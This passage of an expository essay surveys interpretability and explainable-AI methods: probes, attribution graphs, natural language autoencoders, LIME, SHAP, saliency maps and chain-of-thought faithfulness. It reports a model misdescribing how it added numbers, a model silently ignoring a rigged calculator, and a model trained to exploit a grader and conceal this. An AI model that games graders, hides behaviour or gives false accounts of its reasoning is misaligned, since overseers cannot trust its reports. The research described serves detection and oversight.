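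The researchers then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate classifier that learns to predict something from the network's internal values, called activations. Here, the probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. Flexible probes got 88% to 98% of squares right, while linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, got 76% to 79%. When the researchers altered the activations to change the board they represented, the network's predictions changed too.

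*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, a 2023 follow-up, explained why linear probes had done badly. It found that the network stores whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than the disc's colour, so a disc's label changes after each move unless that move captures the disc. A linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" read the board very accurately. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and found board layouts in all of them.

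However, a probe can score well by picking up simpler information than it is meant to detect. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much of an Othello board can be predicted without computing captures. A simple record of which squares had been played, by whom and how long ago was enough to predict 80% of squares correctly. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so it is no evidence that the network represents the board. But the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the simple record and a perfect score, so the Othello finding holds at least in that form.

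Another famous claim held up less well. Researchers had trained probes to predict a user's age from a language model's activations with 98% accuracy, and took this as a sign that the model forms a representation of its user. Garg also got 98% with a simple classifier that used only the wording of the conversations. The model may still form such a representation, but the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that it does.

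The Othello network's board is simpler than the process that updates it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Researchers who studied the updating step found evidence of many small rules, each covering a few squares, and no single compact procedure.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* provides a second example. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, represents the best moves for later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations.

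So the strong version of the argument's first step, that networks contain no concepts, is false. The Othello network represents the board internally in a form that a linear probe can read, and changing that representation changes the output, which meets Fodor's demand for parts that cause something. The mild version still holds, because the network contains no statement of the rule about trapped discs that a program could quote, as MYCIN quoted rule 37.

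### From neurons to a diagram

A probe can find only what a researcher has already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is a set of activations from the model under study. The code has far more units than there are activations, but training penalises activity in the code, so only a few units are active at once:

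loss = rebuilding error + λ × total activity in the code

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. For the four payment neurons above, the autoencoder could copy n1 to n4 into its code, so that every payment activates two code units. Or it could use one code unit per kind of payment, so that a gambling payment activates a single unit, which writes 1s back to n1 and n2. Both codes rebuild the neurons perfectly, but one unit per kind halves the activity, so training favours it. Researchers then look at what activates each unit and guess a label for it, such as "gambling", sometimes with good results.

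Features are only the parts of a computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way to connect them into an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affected each other and the output for one prompt. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. The method has six steps:

1. Researchers train a stand-in for the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the neurons in each layer will pass on. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, the stand-in had 30 million features.
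2. They run one prompt and record the gap between the stand-in and the real model as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the real model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. With these corrections, the stand-in gives exactly the real output for that prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight between them. In the counting network, h1 contributed 1 × 1 = 1 to the flag on the Lisbon payment and h2 contributed 0 × −2 = 0.
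4. A program removes features and connections that had little influence. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. People label the remaining features and group similar ones together.
6. They return to the real model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct path to the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's answer became "Sacramento".

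A medical example comes closer to what a reviewer would want. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver results, and prompted the model to name one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the researchers had not mentioned it. The features for pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by those for blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. A doctor who typed WHY into MYCIN got the same kind of answer, which gave a diagnosis under consideration and the findings that pointed to it.

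### How a model adds 36 and 59

In the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps, and found two main routes running in parallel.

One route is approximate, with features for adding something near 57, then for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and finally for a sum near 92. The other route handles the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The routes then combine to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

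The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes, with no sign of carrying in either.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanation of how it does sums doesn't match its method because it learned the two separately. It learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but had to learn to do sums through training that contained no such instructions.

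The model's reply is a good justification, since carrying the 1 does give 95, but it is false as an explanation of how the model got the answer. A reviewer could not tell this from the reply, because both methods give the same answer.

The tracing also showed that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active in text that contains no written sum, which a person reviewing sums would not have guessed. One example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995, the year the volume appeared, and the model used the feature to predict that year. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

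### How much the diagrams leave out

These are cases that worked, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. In one failure, they described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps to separate two likely heart problems, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had chosen it for that reason.

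The method loses information at several stages. Without the corrections in step 2, the best stand-in for a smaller test model predicted the same next word as that model only half the time. The error nodes make up the difference but don't explain it. The graphs show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the attention patterns moved it. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude finds the opposite of "small", the graph missed a crucial step because it ran through the attention patterns.

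More worryingly, the stand-in may reach the same output as the real model through different steps. In a toy model whose workings researchers knew, stand-ins of this type sometimes replaced a chain of steps with several single steps in parallel. Swapping Texas for California is good evidence against this in the Dallas case, because the swap worked on the real model, but every new graph needs its own test.

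The raw graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, and a simplified one still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, plus more time for follow-up tests. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while reviewers often deal with documents of thousands of words.

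The argument's second step therefore needs rewording. Researchers can sometimes turn part of a network's saved calculations into a short account that holds up when tested, but they can't do so whenever they want.

### Models that put activations into words

Newer methods try to produce English instead of diagrams. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. One model they tested had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about the word "tree" without ever writing it, and the oracle named the word.

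Such answers are hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. The oracle would then be working the case out for itself, which is the argument's objection to the human reviewer.

In May 2026 another Anthropic team introduced natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA starts as two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructed list is close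 to the original. Anthropic explains that this indirect test is necessary because nobody knows what an activation really means, so nobody can grade the description directly.

The researchers measure success as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. Left to themselves, the two copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train them on summaries written by another Claude model. That gets the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

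The NLA's descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began. In one conversation, they did so even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found that someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

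In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

The team also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In a description of a model partway through a rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", adjusted related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. The model switched to rhymes with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is decent evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, but the failures suggest that they also miss a lot.

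### Whether the descriptions are true

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading, because these can be compared with the text itself. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable than claims that appeared only once.

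Such errors are unsurprising given the training method, because even the name of the wrong Korean chronicle indicates that the text is about Korean history, which can help the reconstructor rebuild the activation. Reconstruction suffered most when the researchers deleted true claims, and it suffered more when they deleted on-topic false claims than when they deleted unrelated ones. But the differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims.

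*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this weakness. In 40 conversations, a scoring model compared the true account of an activation with eight accounts of other activations, and it picked the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were instead fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four claims made false, it picked the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can therefore identify an activation and still be wrong about what a reviewer wants to know, a criticism also made in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

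Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behavior. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activations that would fit its words. In three model families, this slowed the increase in unsupported details.

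In the most recent work, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) tested whether NLAs could expose knowledge a model had not revealed and detect when the model had been misled by a hint or had invented something. Giving the NLA activations from several layers and several words at once improved the results, and other changes reduced false claims, but long training still made some results worse.

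### One reviewer and one case

An ordinary reviewer would first need access to the model's internal numbers, which attribution graphs and NLAs both require. Companies that sell access to a closed model generally don't provide them. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for this kind of research, lets anyone with a browser read NLA descriptions for several models with public weights. Free software such as PyPI's *circuit-tracer* draws attribution graphs for models with public weights, but only if they already have a trained stand-in.

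The tools also cost money to train and run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main training stage for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so running it on every token of a transcript becomes impractical when the transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens.

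If a hospital paid for all this, the doctor reviewing the pregnancy case could get a finished, labelled graph showing that the preeclampsia features lay behind the suggested question. The graph would be faithful to the model, and the doctor could use it in seconds, but a competent doctor would have thought of preeclampsia anyway. The graph would be much more useful if the model had relied on something strange, but then the doctor would need to know whether the strange feature was real or an artefact of the method. Finding out takes a specialist and another experiment. An NLA description is quicker to read, but a doctor with only one description of one patient would struggle to spot a plausible false detail.

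In the rigged calculator example, the reviewer can spot the problem without any of these tools, because the log contains 492 and the answer contains 491. The NLA helps explain why the model ignored the calculator, which matters mostly to the people who can retrain the model.

One investigation by those people can also serve millions of cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in an automated grader and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause even without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Like the discovery of the asthma rule in the pneumonia models, such an investigation needs to be done only once. A reviewer could then receive a specific warning, such as "this model sometimes ignores its calculator", and compare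 the two numbers.

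## What explainable-AI methods report

Attribution graphs and NLAs need a network's internal numbers, which most reviewers never get. Many explainable-AI methods need only permission to run the network on inputs the user chooses, so the bank could attach their results to every flag. The reviewer would then see more than the input and the output, and the argument's third step would be false as it stands. But this extra material is useful only if it is true of the network, and different methods report very different things about the same payment.

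### The smallest change that lifts the flag

A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that would have produced a different output. Given an input x and a network f, a program searches for

x* = the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which f(x′) is the output someone wanted

The Lisbon payment is (1, 0), with the card abroad and the phone at home. If d counts how many inputs differ, the search finds two answers. The network would have let the payment through if the phone had also been abroad, (1, 1), or if the card had been at home, (0, 0).

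Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the network once on the changed input, which makes counterfactuals unusually trustworthy. Their weakness is that somebody has to choose which ones to show. In the loan example from Gilpin and colleagues, the refused applicant might have succeeded with $1,000 more income a month, but also with a different gender or ethnicity. A lender that mentioned only the income would be telling the truth but omitting the more serious fact that a different gender or ethnicity could also have changed the decision.

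### A simple model fitted around one case

LIME tries thousands of changes and summarises what happened. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it works like this:

1. Divide the case into parts a person can understand, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many variants by removing parts at random, and run the model on each.
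3. Give each variant a weight according to how similar it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model g to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few parts.
5. Show the person the weights in g.

The fitting step minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the variants z, π(z) is the similarity weight, and Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations.

For the fraud check, let z1 be 1 if a variant has the card where it is in the Lisbon payment, and let z2 be 1 if it has the phone where it is. Suppose the payment itself gets a weight of 1, variants with one change get 1/4, and the variant with both changes gets 1/16. The best fit is then

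g = −0.28 + 0.6·z1 + 0.6·z2

This gives 0.92 for the Lisbon payment, close to the network's output of 1, and correctly indicates that both locations support the flag. But it gives −0.28 for the payment with both locations reversed, which the network also flags with an output of 1. The weights also depend on the chosen neighbourhood. If all four payments count equally, both weights are zero and g is 0.5 everywhere. If distant payments count for almost nothing, both weights approach 1.

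Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews. The words each classifier used were known, and there were at most ten per review. LIME found more than 90% of them on average. The researchers also noted that LIME's weighted sum can't be faithful to a model that is strongly non-linear even near the input being explained, and that removing patches of a photograph can't explain a model that calls all sepia photographs "retro".

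### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the inputs are the players and the output is the payoff. We start from a comparison case, called the baseline, and switch its inputs one at a time to their values in the actual case, noting how much each switch changes the output. The order can matter, so an input's credit is its average change over all possible orders:

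φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based the popular method SHAP on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

With (0, 0) as the baseline for the Lisbon payment, switching the card to "abroad" raises the output from 0 to 1. The phone is at home in both the baseline and the payment, so it doesn't change the output, whichever input is switched first. The card gets a credit of 1 and the phone gets 0.

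If the holidaymaker's payment, (1, 1), is the baseline, only the phone differs, because the card is abroad in both cases. The card therefore gets a credit of 0 and the phone gets 1.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Card's credit | Phone's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| both at home (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both abroad (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the Lisbon payment itself (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the reverse (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
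| average of all four | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the fourth row, both inputs differ from the baseline, yet neither gets any credit. Whichever input switches first changes the output from 1 to 0, and the second changes it back to 1, so each input's changes cancel out over the two orders. The last row is the average of the other four. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this averaging works in general.

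### Why one output has three explanations

The credits always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline's output, so changing the baseline changes what they explain. The first row explains why the network flagged this payment when it would let through one made at home. The second row makes the same comparison with a payment made on holiday. The last row explains why the output is 0.5 above average. All three explanations are correct, but a reviewer who sees only "card 1, phone 0" may not know which baseline was used.

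Software often uses a baseline of all zeros. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against this because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If the bank's programmer had coded "abroad" as 0 and "home" as 1, the all-zeros baseline would be the holidaymaker's payment, and all the credit would move from the card to the phone.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only credits of this kind that meet three reasonable conditions, one of which is that they add up to the output. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that this uniqueness means little, because v(S) can be defined in many ways. One popular definition averages the output over real cases that have the same values for the inputs in S as the case being explained. In their example, a model computes y² and ignores its other input, x. The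 case being explained has x = 5 and y = 5, so the output is 25. In nearly all other cases both inputs are 1 or 2, and the average output is about 2.5. Either value is enough to identify the rare case, so x and y each get half of the 22.5 difference. This could give a false alarm to an auditor checking whether a model used a forbidden characteristic.

No row in the table contains the rule "flag a disagreement", because the rule depends on how the two locations combine and each credit belongs to only one location. A network that flagged every card abroad and ignored phones would also get credits of 1 and 0 against the baseline (0, 0).

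One possible fix is to credit groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate credits fail even for some very simple functions, and that group credits can succeed. A credit of 1 for "card and phone together" would be less misleading here, though the reviewer still wouldn't learn from it how the two combine.

The table is also the same for the counting network and the comparing network, because it depends only on outputs that the two share. LIME and the basic form of SHAP are therefore in much the same position as the reviewer, since they work from inputs and outputs, though far more of them. They give information about what the network would have done in other cases, but not about the steps between input and output.

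### Saliency maps and random networks

Gradients use the weights as well. The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is how fast the output score S changes when the input xᵢ changes slightly. For an image, a program calculates the gradient for every pixel and draws the pixels with the steepest gradients brightly, which produces a saliency map.

Gradients can distinguish the bank's two networks. Suppose the bank enters 0.9 for a card that is probably abroad, and the phone is at home. Both networks output 0.9. In the counting network, the slope is 1 for both inputs. In the comparing network, it is 1 for the card and −1 for the phone. But a slope describes only the effect of small changes. Raising the phone's input slightly raises the counting network's output, while raising it all the way to 1 lowers the output to 0.1.

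A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline b to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, which gives crisp pictures.

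In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map that looks convincing, such as a crisp outline of a bird, depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change drastically.

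Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, passed the test. Maps from guided backpropagation and the related Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost immediately.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but some of their maps still looked reasonable. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced images that closely resembled the maps that failed.

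Later work made the verdict on guided backpropagation less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, whereas a photograph of a single bird may contain little else for a map to outline. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger networks don't consistently produce better maps.

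### When the methods disagree

Data scientists often run several methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 of them for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients. One test used a neural network with only seven inputs, trained on data about defendants scored by COMPAS. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of their top words in the same position. On images,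 agreement depended on whether the methods rated large patches or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

In a separate online study, people who worked with explainable-AI methods saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

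The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since the fraud check has three correct sets of Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this type depends on choices such as the baseline, and that researchers should report those choices with the result. Reporting them would help an expert, but a bank reviewer would have to understand baselines to interpret the credits.

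*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the network itself so that explanation methods agree more. This reduces the inconvenience of conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What a credit does not tell you

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive credit does not reliably mean that more of a feature would raise the output, and that a zero credit does not reliably mean that the feature has no effect. People often read credits in these ways.

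The main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if it treats each input separately whenever the model is a sum of separate terms, one per input. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The simplest case is a model with one input, such as a loan model that uses only income. Suppose it gives an applicant a score of 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the baseline. Any complete method must give income a credit of 0.5, whether the score rises, falls or stays level around the applicant's actual income. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the credit whether earning more would raise the score.

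Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same problem arises with many inputs. A reasonably flexible network can combine any credit with any behaviour close to the case, because its behaviour far from the case can bring the sum to the required value. Someone who sees only the credits therefore cannot guarantee guessing the behaviour close to the case better than by tossing a coin.

That result covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the credits could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tables of data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

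SHAP correctly divides the difference between a model's output and a baseline among the inputs, but it isn't designed to predict the effect of small changes. Reviewers and customers usually want to know what would happen if something were different, and people do use SHAP values to answer that. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

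Their own suggestion is to run the model on many changed inputs and look at the outputs. This works, but it can take a lot of computation. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, assuming that its output can't change too abruptly.

### Two applicants and two models

Correlated inputs create another problem for rankings of which inputs matter most to a model overall. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, the trained model can rely on either one, and which one may depend on the random numbers used at the start of training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order.

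A lender's model might use income and the ratio of debt to income. SHAP may rank income first after one training run and the debt ratio first after the next. Researchers found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the credit SHAP gives each input over at least 25 separately trained models reduced ranking reversals to below 1% and ranked interchangeable inputs as tied.

The average across the 25 models is useful for learning what matters in the data. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models refused the loan. If that model relied on income, a tie between income and debt ratio is wrong about how it made the decision, even though the tie is a stable result for the group.

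### Credits for words and documents

These methods also apply to language models, with words or documents as the inputs. The number of sets in the Shapley formula doubles with each added input, so an exact calculation is impractical except for short texts. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain how language models classify financial text, lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation.

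Occlusion, which takes less computation, masks one word of the prompt and measures how much the probability of the model's answer drops. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares occlusion with other methods on six models, keeping the answer fixed in each test. A large drop shows that the answer depended on the word, but not how the model used it. If a prompt says "the patient is not allergic to penicillin", masking "not" may change the recommended drug. A high score for "not" is then correct, but the reviewer still has to work out how the model interpreted the sentence.

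When a language model answers from documents, a reviewer may also want to know which document it relied on. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed to find out by having a language model split the answer into key points and score how well each document supports each point. The scores help a reviewer check how well the documents justify the answer, but they may not show how the model produced it, because a document can support a point that the model already knew.

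*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts existing methods to separate passages the model used from passages it could have done without. One of its rules counts a passage as used if it gets at least an equal share of the total credit, which is a quarter when there are four passages. Four shares that add up to 1 can't all be below a quarter, so if there is any credit to share, the rule always counts at least one passage as used, even when the model answered from memory.

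Researchers can also calculate credits for features inside a language model instead of words in its prompt. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this for GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, as it judged whether film reviews were positive. They compared SHAP's credits with the effects of switching features off or strengthening them. Credits calculated for each review were better than overall averages at showing which way a feature pushed the answer. Their apparent advantage in showing which features mattered most came only from differences in which features were active. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for intervening on the model.

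### Finding a faulty shortcut

Explainable AI has its best results when people look for a pattern across many cases. Around 1900, a horse called Hans seemed to understand questions, until investigators found that it was reading the questioners' faces. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses the horse's name for models that succeed by relying on similar cues. One such model, an image classifier, recognised horses by a copyright tag that often appeared on horse photographs.

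Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem in a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on ordinary websites about the two subjects.

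A version of the classifier trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the test posts, at 88.6%, but better on the websites, at 69.0%. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the wrong classifier. People with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the right one after seeing a few explanations of each. Other participants improved the worse classifier considerably by deleting suspicious words over three rounds, which took each person an average of 3.6 minutes per round.

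In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After LIME highlighted the parts of each photograph that had influenced the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so seeing the predictions again may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

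Shortcuts are common enough to make such searches worthwhile. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found them in every model it studied, all built to spot unusual images. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found them widespread in models trained without labels.

These successes are compatible with the poor results of Bilodeau and colleagues, who examined what a credit reveals about one input in one case. A person hunting for shortcuts can ignore many misleading credits and follow up only those that keep recurring. They can also easily test a suspected shortcut on the model by deleting "Posting" or painting out the snow and seeing whether the output changes.

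### A fact about the model and a reason about the case

In the husky experiment, LIME showed that the classifier relied on snow, but the students used their own experience of dogs and weather to judge that snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. Gilpin and colleagues point out that such methods can show which inputs led to an output but not why those inputs were important.

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by changing the network and checking whether the maps changed too. The same test shows how a reviewer's reasons differ from SHAP's credits. Suppose the bank secretly replaced its fraud check with a network that ignores phones and flags every card used abroad. Averaged over all four cases, SHAP's credit for the card's location would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and its credit for the phone's would fall from 0.25 to 0. The Lisbon payment would still be flagged, so the reviewer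 would see the same payment and the same flag, and would still write "possible stolen card".

Giving the reviewer SHAP's credits or a saliency map doesn't automatically fix this, because people tend to supply the missing explanation themselves. When an image network labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, LIME highlighted the area around the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the fretboard had caused the mistake and that the network was behaving reasonably. They may be right, but the highlighted patches show only where the evidence was. They used their own knowledge of what guitars look like to infer that the network had confused two similar fretboards.

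A careful reviewer can separate the two kinds of statement. For the Lisbon payment, the reviewer could write: "The flag disappears if the phone is also abroad. A card used far from its owner's phone may be stolen." The first sentence is about the network, and the bank can check it by running the network once. The second is the reviewer's own reason for thinking the flag makes sense.

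## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

The bank's fraud check outputs a single number. A language model doing the same job could write "the card is in Lisbon but the phone is in Leeds, so somebody may have stolen the card" and then output "flag". The reviewer would see what appears to be the model's own reason. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It looks like a record of reasoning, which, according to step 2 of the argument, networks do not keep.

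Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers whose models or datasets used written reasoning, 244 presented it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did.

### What the text does for the model

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far, including everything it has already written, through its layers and picks a likely continuation. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many calculations the model can do in a row before it has to write the next token.

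Suppose a small model can do only two calculations in a row per run, and the prompt is "start with 4, double it, subtract 3, multiply by 6, add 1". The running totals are 8, 5, 30 and 31. The model gets no further than 5 if it has to answer immediately, but if it can write first, it writes "5", reads it back in on the next run and reaches 31. The text is working memory, and the answer depends on it, so changing the written 5 to a 6 would make the model answer 37.

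Suppose a bigger model can do all four calculations in one run. It might compute 31 before writing anything, then write out 8, 5 and 30 as steps leading to it, because worked solutions in its training data look like that. Changing one of those numbers might not affect the answer. The written steps could even describe the wrong method. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying a 1, but it had not computed the sum that way.

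A reader cannot tell these two texts apart, and real reasoning can mix both. Companies train "reasoning models" to write at length before answering, largely by rewarding good final results. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that training puts no direct pressure on a model to hide anything in it. But this kind of training doesn't reward accurate self-description either, because the text only has to help the model reach a good answer.

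### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't compare the text with the whole process behind an answer, so they plant one cause and check whether the text mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the standard test:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
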